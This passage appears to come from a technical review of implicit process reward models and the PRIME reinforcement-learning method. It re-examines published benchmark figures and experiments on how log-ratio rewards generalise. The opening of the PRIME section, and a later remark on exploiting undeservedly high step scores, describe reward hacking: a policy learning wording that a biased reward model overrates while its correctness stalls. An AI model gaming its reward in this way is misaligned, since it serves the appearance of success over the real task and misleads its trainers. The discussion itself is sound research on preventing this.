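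The second figure is less damning than it looks, because even a perfect signal would do badly on this test. The result of a completion depends on the chance of success before the token, the change due to the token, and luck. A perfect one-token signal would measure the change exactly but carry no information about the other two, so its correlation with the result would be the standard deviation of the changes divided by that of the results. The fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B model solves about 33% of MATH-500, which gives right-or-wrong results a standard deviation of 0.47. If a candidate token typically shifts the chance of success by 0.05, a perfect signal's correlation would be 0.05 / 0.47, or about 0.11.

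With 2,500 candidates, the sampling error of a correlation is at least 0.02, so the observed 0.0226 can't be distinguished from zero. It is clearly below 0.11, which is the ceiling if tokens typically shift the chance by 0.05. In that case, the one-token signal captures only a small part of what there is to know. But if tokens typically shift the chance by 0.01, the ceiling drops to 0.02, and a perfect signal would produce about the observed correlation. Nobody seems to have measured which shift is closer to the truth. Most of the candidates are also tokens that the policy would rarely write. In a separate count, an average position had only 1.33 tokens with a probability of at least 10%.

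More completions would settle the question. With 64 from each candidate, the sampling noise in the average result has a standard deviation of 0.06, and comparing only candidates at the same cut removes the differences between problems. If tokens shift the chance of success by 0.05, a perfect signal would then reach a correlation of about 0.65. This takes 160,000 completions, which is a lot of compute but not unreasonable for a model this small.

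Gao and colleagues caution against reading the one-token signal as an estimate of the long-run result. They describe it as a local signal that pulls the policy towards text the reward model prefers. Whether this helps the policy has to be judged from the reinforcement-learning experiments.

### Other ways to get step scores from outcomes

Other methods also derive step scores from outcome labels, and comparing them with the log-ratio helps show how many of the log-ratio's problems come from the labels.

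*AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) turns an explicit model's value predictions into step labels. The model trains on outcome labels with a squared-error loss, so its best possible prediction is the prefix value. Each step label depends on the relative change in value, (value after − value before) / value before. If this is −0.5 or lower, the method labels the step and everything after it wrong. In the ticket solution, the relative changes are +0.29 for step 1 and −0.89 for step 2, so the method correctly labels step 1 right and step 2 wrong. It also avoids penalising a valid but clumsy step that lowers the chance from 90% to 60%, a relative change of −0.33. But it misses a real mistake that the policy repairs four times out of five.

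Lu and colleagues tested the rule on calculation errors, which they define as expressions whose two sides don't match numerically. They report a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90 at the threshold of −0.5, and a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.80 at −0.9. The resulting F1 of 0.88 is hard to compare with an F1 on ProcessBench, where many errors are bad deductions or missing justifications that a calculator can't detect. But the result does show that a model trained only on outcomes can learn to respond to a calculation error in the middle of a solution.

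Converting the predictions into step labels added little. A new model trained only on those labels chose the right answer from five candidates on GSM8K slightly less often than the original outcome-trained model, by 1.3 to 2.7 points depending on which model generated the candidates. This is expected, since the labels contain no information that the original model lacked.

*FreePRM* skips the intermediate model and labels every step of a correct solution "right" and every step of an incorrect one "wrong". Many of these labels are false, so the model predicts three probabilities for each step (right, wrong and buffer) that add up to 1. The loss pushes the sum of the right and buffer probabilities towards 1 for a step labelled "right", and the sum of the wrong and buffer probabilities towards 1 for a step labelled "wrong". If a step occurs in both correct and incorrect solutions, the model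 can satisfy both labels by giving it a high buffer probability.

Without a constraint, the model could put everything in the buffer and learn nothing. Sun and colleagues prevent this by using a random draw at each step, with a chance equal to the buffer probability, to decide whether the buffer counts. The last step gets no buffer and more weight in the loss because it is most closely tied to the outcome.

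A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions without their step labels reached a reported F1 of 53.0. The same base model scored 28.9 when trained with those step labels and 56.5 when trained with the human labels of PRM800K. At face value, training on outcome labels with a good noise model nearly matches training on human step labels, and scores 24 points higher than training on step labels made by sampling continuations.

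There are reasons to discount this result. It depends heavily on the weight of the last step. Runs on 20% of the data scored 34.3 with a weight of 1, 49.1 with 3, 35.9 with 5 and 31.4 with 7. The amount of data also had an erratic effect, with scores of 49.1 from 20% of the data, 41.7 from 40% and 53.0 from all of it. These swings suggest that two runs with the same settings might differ by several points. Sun and colleagues also chose both the weight and the threshold of 0.9 by looking at ProcessBench scores. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels passed about 95% of fault-free solutions in every problem set but located only 4% of the errors in Omni-MATH, as a model does when its threshold is too lenient. Some of the 24 points may come from tuning one threshold and not the other.

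Sun and colleagues describe ProcessBench as split by whether the final answer is correct, when it is split by whether any step is wrong. This error is only in the description. Their accuracies on GSM8K, 63.8% and 88.6%, correspond to 132 of 207 faulty solutions and 171 of 193 fault-free ones, which are the benchmark's own groups. A split by final answer would have 200 solutions in each group and could not produce these percentages.

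With these reservations, FreePRM and IPVRM, which both apply the outcome label to every prefix, find errors much better than models trained with a loss on the whole answer. The ordinary implicit PRM therefore seems to be weak at this task largely because only its total score for the answer is trained.

### Right answers with wrong steps

The hardest case for any reward learned from outcomes is a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These 521 solutions make up almost a quarter of all the faulty ones.

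The benchmark counts faulty solutions that reach the right answer together with those that end in a wrong one, and the published scores for log-ratio rewards don't separate the two. A hypothetical model that found every first error in solutions with wrong answers, but marked every solution with a right answer as error-free, would have an average F1 of 89, higher than o1-mini's score and roughly twice IPVRM's best. All the results in this section are therefore compatible with reward models that never find an error in a solution with a right answer.

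The AutoPSV test comes close to answering the question but does not. Lu and colleagues define precision as the proportion of samples "with correct final answers but exhibiting hallucinatory errors" in the reasoning. This is not the usual definition, so it is unclear whether 0.85 is the share of solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning or the share of flagged errors that were real.

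*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem through the model's design. For each step, the model estimates the probability that it breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one, then uses these to work out whether the solution is valid at each point. The outcome label constrains only the final state, so a correct ending no longer implies that every earlier step was correct. However, the model also trains on human step labels from a fifth of PRM800K, and a language model filters doubtful cases out of its outcome labels. The method uses outcome labels to supplement a limited set of step labels, so it can't show what a model would learn from outcome labels alone.

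No published test of a log-ratio reward appears to score the 521 solutions separately. This would need no new annotation, because each ProcessBench entry records whether the final answer was correct. If the scores follow the prefix value, they should miss errors that rarely make the final answer wrong, such as a missing justification.

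## Tests of what log-ratio rewards respond to

The ProcessBench solutions differ from a reward model's training answers in format, author and task, so a low score there could have several causes. A controlled comparison trains a log-ratio model and an explicit model on the same answer pairs with the same preference loss, then tests both on new answers. Rafailov and colleagues left the outcome of such a comparison open when they introduced DPO in 2023. Their early results suggested that DPO handles unfamiliar data about as well as PPO with an explicit reward, but they asked for a more comprehensive study.

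### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran the comparison on three open models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each kind of reward model on one of three collections of ranked answers. People chose the better answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4 chose them in UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward, on unseen pairs from the training collection and on pairs from five other collections. Guessing gives 50%. They tuned the learning rate and the number of training passes separately for each kind of reward model. The table averages the results over the three open models.

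| Training data | Same collection: log-ratio | Same collection: explicit | Other collections: log-ratio | Other collections: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

Log-ratio and explicit reward models perform equally well on the collection they were trained on. On other collections, both lose more than ten points, and the log-ratio models trail by 2.8 points on average. The explicit model leads there in all nine combinations of language model and training data, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the log-ratio model led by 3.6 points on unseen pairs from HH-RLHF but trailed by 2.0 on the other collections.

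The other collections differ from the training data in their prompts, answers and judges. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two narrower tests on Gemma-2B. In one, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but took new answers from versions of Llama-3-8B. In the other, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had judged. The explicit model did better in both.

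There were exceptions on individual test sets. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the log-ratio version of Gemma-2B scored 73.6% and the other version 62.0% after training on Chatbot Arena. After training on UltraFeedback, the log-ratio version scored 71.7% and the other 83.0%. None of the training datasets was about reasoning, which Lin and colleagues left to later work.

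The gap also affected training. Lin and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from a DPO-trained Gemma-2B, used either an explicit reward model or the log-ratio reward to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs. After two rounds, the share of answers that beat GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval benchmark had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the log-ratio reward.

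### Judging answers without being able to write them

One explanation, which Lin and colleagues cite as a conjecture from earlier work, is that a log-ratio model has to learn a harder task. It can raise an answer's reward only by becoming more likely to write that answer, and writing a good answer is usually harder than recognising one.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* argues against this explanation with a theorem and an experiment. The theorem, described earlier, limits how much more often a model has to write correct answers to score them above incorrect ones by a margin δ. The proof constructs a model that stays within this limit. One way to build such a model is to multiply the reference model's probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), then divide all the probabilities by the constant that makes them sum to 1. Every correct answer then scores exactly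 δ above every incorrect one. The constant is at least 1, so the chance of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

This shows that a model can judge well and write badly, but not that ordinary training will produce such a model. The experiment with Hamiltonian cycles shows that it can. The researchers also trained explicit models on the same 1,000 networks, each with one valid route and one invalid one. On 200 new networks, the explicit models ranked 98.0% of the pairs correctly, against 99.3% for the log-ratio models, a difference of about three pairs. The log-ratio models wrote no valid route in one attempt at each of the 1,200 networks, so their success rate was very probably below 0.3%. Other values of beta and the learning rate gave similar results.

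Both kinds of model did well here, so the experiment doesn't explain why log-ratio models do worse elsewhere, but it makes the harder task an unlikely reason.

### How training on one pair moves the reward of another answer

The paper's own explanation starts from a single training update. To keep the mathematics manageable, the researchers assume that the network's hidden states stay fixed and that training changes only the last layer. They then calculate how an update on one pair of answers changes the reward of a third answer that the model has not seen. For an explicit model, the change is

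change in reward = η · g · ⟨h(new), h(preferred) − h(rejected)⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, g is the probability that the current model gives to the wrong ordering, and h is the hidden state at the end of an answer. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ is large when two vectors point in similar directions, so the new answer's reward rises if its hidden state is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. The answer's wording affects the reward only through the hidden state, which tends to reflect meaning.

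For a log-ratio model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the inner product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by η · g · β² and by a coefficient ρ. Pairs with the preferred answer count positively and pairs with the rejected answer negatively. For a new token a and a training token b,

ρ = [1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap,

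where the overlap is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the products of the two next-token probabilities. If a and b are the same token, ρ is positive. If they are different tokens that could each have stood in the other's place, ρ is likely to be negative. Synonyms are often such tokens.

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and every answer is one word. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.2, "no" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1, so the overlap is 0.34. Training uses a single pair, in which "yes" is preferred to "no". The table gives each answer's change in reward, omitting factors shared by all four.

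| Answer | Change due to the preferred "yes" | Change due to the rejected "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.70 |
| certainly | −0.36 | +0.06 | −0.30 |
| no | −0.36 | −0.94 | −1.30 |
| nope | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.30 |

The update raises the score of the preferred answer, "yes", and lowers that of "no". Because probabilities must add up to 1, the log-probabilities of all other words then shift by the same amount. The reward of "certainly" therefore falls by exactly as much as that of "nope", even though "certainly" means the same as "yes". An explicit reward model would raise the reward of "certainly" if its hidden state were closer to that of "yes" than to that of "no".

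Theorem 2 of the paper extends this to a full training run with one-token answers and fixed hidden states. For any two words missing from the training answers, the difference between their log-ratio rewards never changes during training. It starts at 0 because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. The explicit model can rank the same pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

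The theorem describes an extreme case, because real answers have many tokens and share most of their vocabulary with the training data, and real training also changes the hidden states. The paper's experiments train all the parameters on longer answers.

### Agreement in other words

The first experiment resembles the one-word example. The researchers used prompts from Persona, a data set of questions about whether a language model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "Considering the statement, I say no", and trained models of both kinds to prefer agreement. Then they tested the models on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The base models were four small models from the Pythia, Qwen and Llama families.

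Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly, on the 80 training prompts and on 40 new ones. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the log-ratio models scored 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones. The log-ratio models therefore preferred the wrong answer almost every time, whereas guessing would score about 50%.

The choice of sentences may explain why the result was so far below 50%. Two of the four disagreeing training answers begin with "My", as in "My judgement: no", so training should make "My" a less probable first word. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", while both disagreeing ones begin with "I", which opens none of the training answers. A reward that falls because a sentence opens with "My" is responding to the kind of token-level cue the paper warns about. But with only two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases,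 the experiment gives little evidence of how often rewording an ordinary answer would reverse its ranking.

### Paraphrases, translations and other subjects

The larger experiment used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained reward models on 2,000 general chat pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from RewardMATH. They ran each combination three times and checked that both kinds of model fitted the training data about equally well, with accuracy above 99%.

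For the tests of wording, GPT-4.1 rewrote 200 unseen UltraFeedback pairs to keep their meaning but share as few words as possible with the originals. It also translated the pairs into French and Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and found that one had changed the meaning. The other tests used 200 pairs each from RewardMATH and from the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench. The table shows the average accuracy.

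| Test pairs | Trained on chat: log-ratio | Trained on chat: explicit | Trained on mathematics: log-ratio | Trained on mathematics: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 64.6 | 75.2 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9 | 68.7 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 61.6 | 64.5 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
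| RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 73.7 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| RewardBench, code | 83.0 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 60.4 |

After training on chat, the explicit model beat the log-ratio model on the paraphrases in all 18 matched runs. The accuracies don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that log-ratio models are less robust to changes of wording. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.7 points for the log-ratio models and 6.5 for the explicit models, so the gap of about 11 points was already there on the original answers. The researchers attribute that earlier gap to wording too, because unseen answers from the same collection express similar content in different words and so are themselves a mild change of wording.

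The translations fit this explanation less well. Translation changes almost every word, but the log-ratio models lost only 3.0 points in French and 3.4 in Spanish, compared with 10.7 and 9.0 for the explicit models. The log-ratio models must have learned something that translation preserves, though the experiment can't show whether that was answer quality or something simpler, such as length or layout.

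The gap on the original answers also looks large compared with the results of Lin and colleagues, whose log-ratio models were only 1.7 points behind on unseen pairs after training on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs instead of 2,000. Models that have nearly memorised a small training set may rely more on its exact words. If so, more data would narrow the gap.

On other subjects, the log-ratio models did as well or better. After training on chat, they led by 22 points on the RewardBench mathematics pairs and by 8 on code, and they were level on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, they led by 14 points on code, but neither kind of model did better than guessing on chat. The researchers leave the reason to later work. This result counts against the view that log-ratio models learn only surface features, unless surface features can also separate good code from bad.

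The mathematics results are the closest to what an implicit PRM does, but they are hard to interpret. On the RewardBench mathematics pairs, the log-ratio models trained on mathematics did no better than chance, while those trained on chat scored 73.7%. The explicit models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 98.8% after training on mathematics and 51.3% after training on chat. Their 98.8% is higher than their accuracy on unseen pairs from their own training collection, so some easy feature probably separates the RewardBench pairs, and it need not be mathematical correctness. The researchers count this test as a change of wording because both collections are about mathematics, but the problems and the sources of the answers may differ too. Yuan and colleagues' log-ratio models, which had far more training data, did carry over to answers by other language models.

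### Checking other causes

The paper also tests two other possible causes, using models trained from Llama-3.1-8B on chat data. The first is that a log-ratio reward depends on the hidden states throughout the answer, and the intermediate ones might be misleading. Explicit models that used the average of all the hidden states behaved like ordinary explicit models, which is evidence against this. The second is that the reference model might distort the reward, but log-ratio models without one showed the same dependence on wording. Removing the reference model also made little difference to best-of-N selection.

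The researchers also trained a reward model that reads the prompt and the answer, then a question asking whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Like a log-ratio model, it gets its reward from next-token probabilities. But after training on chat, it scored 66.6% on the reworded and translated answers, about the same as the ordinary explicit models (66.5%) and well above the log-ratio models (60.2%). It also ranked the Persona paraphrases perfectly. The log-ratio models' weakness therefore seems to come from adding up the probabilities of the answer's own words.

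### From whole answers to single steps

These experiments score only complete answers, and the researchers leave rewards for intermediate steps to later work. Any conclusion about step scores is therefore an inference. The argument for extending the results to steps is that a step's score is a sum of the same token log-ratios, shaped by the same updates. In the ticket problem, training might have raised the reward of "Expanding the bracket gives" because many correct solutions contain that phrase. A correct step that began "Multiplying out, we get" could then score lower than a faulty step that used the familiar phrase.

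A bias toward certain wording may do less harm when comparing steps within one answer than when comparing different answers. The steps of a solution usually have the same author and style, so a bias against that style would lower all their scores by similar amounts and leave their order much the same. The bias would still matter on ProcessBench, where step scores are compared with a fixed threshold. Gao and colleagues link their ProcessBench results to the findings on wording, but do not regard the log-ratio itself as unsuitable.

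The layout of a solution also affects an implicit PRM's rewards. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which compares several PRMs, puts a blank line after each step for every trained model except the implicit PRM. The extra tokens would change the probabilities from which the implicit PRM computes its rewards.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) found that rephrasing ProcessBench solutions changed the scores of two released PRMs by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, though neither PRM uses log-ratio rewards. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin et al., 2026) tested five PRM-style models on 4,687 solutions after adding extra steps, reordering steps or inserting expressions of confidence. Extra steps inflated the scores of the worst-affected model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, at a rate of 47.6%. The edits in *EST-PRM* change a solution's structure and tone more than its wording, so the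 results don't show whether a paraphrased step keeps its score.

A small, direct test of log-ratio rewards would be to write step 2 of the ticket solution in ten ways, five with the mistake and five without, and score each version. If the scores differed more between wordings of the same step than between the correct and incorrect versions, the reward would depend more on the wording than on the algebra. Running two language models over the rephrased solutions that Tiwari and colleagues released would allow a similar check on thousands of examples.

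## PRIME: updating the implicit reward model during reinforcement learning

A reward model's bias towards certain wording does limited harm when the model only ranks finished answers. Reinforcement learning can amplify a small bias because it trains the policy to produce whatever scores well. If a reward model overrates the phrase "Expanding the bracket gives", the policy learns to write it more often, even in problems without brackets. The reward model's training data contained no such text, so its scores for that text can be far too high. The reward then keeps rising while the share of correct answers stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

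In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the growing difference between the policy's current answers and those used to train the reward model. They therefore keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, which would hardly be possible with step labels. Their main training run produced about 606,000 answers in 592 batches. PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, covers 75,000 solutions, so labelling the run by hand would have taken about eight times as much work, with a pause in training for every batch. Steps can also be labelled by sampling continuations, but Cui and colleagues estimate that this requires generating about ten times as many answers. At the speed they measured, that would increase the sampling time per batch from less than five minutes to 47.

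Cui and colleagues based PRIME on the fact that an implicit PRM needs only outcome labels, which the reinforcement learning algorithm already computes to train the policy.

### One iteration

PRIME starts with the policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model as copies of one language model. Training updates the first two and keeps the reference model fixed. Each iteration has seven steps.

1. The policy writes K answers to each of 256 problems. K is 4 by default.
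2. A program checks the answers. The outcome reward o(y) is 1 for a correct mathematics answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For programming problems it is the share of test cases that the code passes.
3. A filter keeps the problems on which the policy's accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.8. With four answers to a mathematics problem, this means one, two or three correct answers.
4. The PRM and the reference model read each remaining answer, and every token gets its log-ratio reward r(yₜ), with beta at 0.05.
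5. The PRM takes a training step on the cross-entropy loss described earlier, with o(y) as the label and R(y), the sum of the answer's token rewards, as the log-odds of a correct answer.
6. The algorithm combines the token rewards from item 4 with the outcome rewards to compute an advantage for every token.
7. The policy takes a training step on the PPO loss, using those advantages.

In the first iteration the PRM and the reference model are identical, so every token reward is 0 and the policy learns from the outcome reward alone. After that, the token rewards reflect what the PRM learned from earlier batches.

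The filter removes problems where all four answers are wrong or all four are right. On such problems, every answer has the same outcome reward, so the outcome term in the advantage is 0 and only the log-ratio rewards could train the policy. The mathematics part of PRIME's training therefore never relies on the token rewards alone, which matters for judging those rewards. Cui and colleagues had other reasons for the filter. It selects problems of medium difficulty and balances the labels for the PRM, and it made training much steadier in a run with outcome rewards only.

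The loss in item 5 constrains only the total R(y), but the advantage uses the parts of that total. Gao and colleagues call this a mismatch between training and use.

### The advantage

The advantage of token t in answer i is

Aₜ = Σₛ γˢ⁻ᵗ · ( r(yₛ) − b ) + o(yⁱ) − ō,

where s runs from t to the end of the answer, ō is the average outcome reward of the other K − 1 answers to the same problem, and b is a similar average of their log-ratio rewards. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and can reduce the weight of later tokens. Comparing an answer with the average of the others is a "leave-one-out" baseline, and the name of the resulting algorithm, RLOO, comes from it.

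The printed formula subtracts the other answers' total rewards at every token, which would count them hundreds of times. But the accompanying text refers to averaged rewards, and the GRPO version of the formula divides each total by the answer's length, so the subtracted term b is presumably a per-token average.

In this example, the faulty ticket solution is one of four sampled answers, two of which are correct. Each step counts as one token, γ is 1, and the step rewards in the table are invented. The other three answers average +0.05, +0.03 and −0.05 per step, so b is +0.01. The outcome term is 0 − 2/3 = −0.67.

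| Step | Log-ratio reward | After subtracting b | Sum from here to the end | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.44 | −1.11 |
| 2 (the error) | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.45 | −1.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.81 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.76 |

The correct first step has a positive reward of its own, but it is pushed down almost as much as the error because its advantage includes the rewards of all later steps. With outcome rewards alone, all four steps would have an advantage of −0.67. The token rewards therefore lower the advantage most for the error and the text before it, and less for the text after it.

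This is less of a problem than it looks, because other answers begin with the same step. If all four answers have four steps and start with step 1, the four advantages for step 1 add up to exactly 0, and its probability doesn't change. But this cancellation needs many samples and depends on token rewards that may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* points out that adding up later rewards amplifies a PRM's errors and lets the policy exploit steps with undeservedly high scores.

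### What the split into tokens changes

When γ = 1, the advantage's sum of log-ratio rewards from token t to the end simplifies to R(y) − Qₜ₋₁, which is the answer's total reward minus the running total before token t.

The running total Qₜ₋₁ depends only on text the policy wrote before choosing token t, which makes it a baseline in policy-gradient terms. Subtracting a baseline changes how much the updates vary from sample to sample, but not their average. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and the baseline's contribution to the update averages to zero.

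PRIME's average update is therefore the same as if each answer received one extra score, R(y) − b·n, where n is the number of tokens. This extra score is 0 when the answer's average token score matches that of the other answers, whatever its length. Splitting the score across tokens doesn't change the average update, but it can speed up learning by reducing noise if the running total predicts the answer's outcome well.

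This is an inference from the formula, and it holds only approximately in practice. The filter makes the selection of answers depend on their outcomes, PPO limits how far each update can move a token's probability, and the policy takes several training steps on the same answers. A discount below 1 would also break the equality.

In the second version of their paper, from September 2025, Cui and colleagues reinterpret the token rewards as potential-based shaping, with the running total as the potential, and conclude that the rewards speed up learning without changing the best policy. But the shaping theorem requires the potential to end at the same value for every answer, and the running total ends at R(y), which varies between answers. Two correct answers can therefore have different total rewards, and the best policy would favour the one that the PRM scores higher. If the theorem did apply,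 a frozen reward model would not change the best policy either, which would weaken the case for updating it.

### The Eurus-2 run

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 230,000 worked answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with the reasoning organised under tags. The fine-tuned model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT, served as the starting policy, the starting PRM and the reference model. They then trained the policy with reinforcement learning on about 150,000 mathematics and programming problems, sampling four answers to each, to produce Eurus-2-7B-PRIME.

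The control run used RLOO with outcome rewards only and lasted 240 iterations, while the PRIME run lasted 592. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and LeetCode and LiveCodeBench are programming tests.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Outcome rewards only, 240 iterations | PRIME, 240 iterations | PRIME, 592 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
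| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| Average of all seven | 28.8 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 43.8 |
| Average of the five mathematics sets | 32.4 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 48.9 |

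The averages in the table are recalculated from the columns. Cui and colleagues print 43.9 for the final PRIME model, a small rounding difference, and 36.9 for the control run, whose seven scores average 38.1. Either the printed control average or one of those scores is a misprint. Using the recalculated average reduces PRIME's lead at 240 iterations from 4.1 points to 2.9.

The two headline gains, 15.1% and 16.7%, are in percentage points over the starting model. The first covers all seven benchmarks, and the second only the five mathematics sets. Cui and colleagues gave both figures in the first version of the paper, in February 2025, and kept them in the second. Their blog post presenting the model lists the gain on each mathematics set, from 5.9 points on Minerva Math to 27.7 on AMC. The post gives the starting model's MATH-500 score as 65.1 instead of 66.2, which explains the difference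 between the mathematics gain of 16.7 and the 16.5 in the table above.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with outcome rewards also improves the starting model a lot, so neither figure isolates the effect of the token rewards. After 240 iterations, the model had gained 9.3 points with outcome rewards alone and 12.2 with PRIME, so about three quarters of PRIME's gain was available without an implicit PRM.

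The comparisons with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Qwen's own instruction-tuned model, need similar care. Cui and colleagues claim a lead on seven benchmarks in the abstract and on five in the introduction. In their table, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME leads on six of the seven and is 0.6 points behind on MATH-500. The claim that it used 10% of the data fits the fine-tuning stage, with 230,000 examples against 2.5 million, but for reinforcement learning it used about 600,000 sampled answers against 2.1 million, or 28%.

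### Sample efficiency

The other two headline figures compare PRIME with the control run on outcome reward for the training problems, averaged over ten iterations, not on test-set accuracy. PRIME reached the control run's final reward in 40% of the iterations, the 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency, and finished with a reward 6.9% higher. Cui and colleagues call the 6.9% a performance improvement on challenging mathematics problems, but don't specify whether it is relative or in percentage points.

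Each iteration takes longer with PRIME than with RLOO because the PRM has to score the answers and train on them. Cui and colleagues measured 680.3 seconds per iteration for PRIME and 530.7 for RLOO. They report the difference as 24%, but it is 28% by these times. PRIME still takes only about half as long overall because it needs 40% as many iterations.

The size of the lead is uncertain because Cui and colleagues report no repeated training runs. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which the starting model solved one and the final model eight. The second version of the paper adds scores averaged over 16 attempts at each problem to reduce the effect of luck in sampling. After 240 iterations, PRIME leads the control run by 17.3% to 15.4% on AIME and by 49.2% to 43.8% on AMC.

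Cui and colleagues ran training for 800 iterations to check whether PRIME's early lead would disappear as the slower method caught up, and PRIME finished 3.7% ahead. With 16 sampled answers per problem instead of four, it was about 4.4% ahead. The lead therefore seems to persist with longer training and with larger groups of answers, which give the outcome reward more information.

### A frozen reward model

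To test online updating, Cui and colleagues compared three versions of PRIME. One used the standard PRM, which starts as a copy of the policy and trains only on the policy's answers. The other two used EurusPRM, an implicit PRM already trained on about 500,000 answers by Llama and Qwen models. Its listed training data has labels only for whole answers. They froze EurusPRM in one of these runs and kept updating it in the other.

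Cui and colleagues paired correct and incorrect answers from the policy and measured how often each PRM scored the correct one higher. The frozen model started well, but its accuracy fell steadily during training, while the accuracy of the two updated models rose. The policy also learned better with the updated EurusPRM than with the frozen one, and these two runs differed only in whether the PRM was updated. The results were published as curves, without a table of final scores.

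The standard PRM did best, although it had no prior training as a reward model. Cui and colleagues suspect that it benefits from learning only on the policy's own answers. This agrees with the earlier evidence that log-ratio rewards carry over badly to unfamiliar text, since a reward model trained on the policy's current answers rarely has to score any other text.

This experiment measures accuracy only on whole answers. A frozen model gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and updating it fixes that, but the same would be true of an ORM that gives each answer a single score. The experiment doesn't show whether the updated model's token scores stay accurate, or were ever accurate. Updating also corrects only errors that outcome labels can detect, so it can't remove a reward for invalid steps that lead to the right final answer.

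In the frozen run, the policy still received the true outcome reward in every iteration, which limits how far it can drift towards answers that score well only under the PRM. The run was therefore not a pure case of reward hacking either.

### Changes that made little difference

By default, PRIME scores a batch and then trains the PRM on it. Cui and colleagues also tried a "double-forward" version, which trains the PRM on the batch and then scores it again. The PRM's accuracy on the answers went up, but the policy's training rewards stayed about the same.

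This would make sense if the gain in accuracy comes from the labels of the same answers that the PRM scores. After the update, the score of the ticket solution reflects its own "incorrect" label, which the outcome term already includes. The default order avoids this duplication because the PRM's scores then depend only on labels from earlier batches. The result also suggests that a PRM's accuracy on whole answers doesn't reliably predict how useful it is in training.

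Changing the reference model also had little effect. The default reference is the fixed starting model, but using the current policy instead saves a pass through a third model, because the algorithm already has the policy's probabilities. By Proposition 3.1 of Yuan and colleagues, the running total is a soft value over the reference model's continuations. With the starting model as the reference, the token rewards therefore describe how that weaker model would continue, rather than how the policy being trained would. If the policy depended on an accurate prefix value, the choice should matter, at least late in training when the two models differ. The two versions had similar training rewards over some 350 iterations. That could mean that the policy doesn't need an accurate value, or that 350 iterations didn't move it far enough from the starting model.

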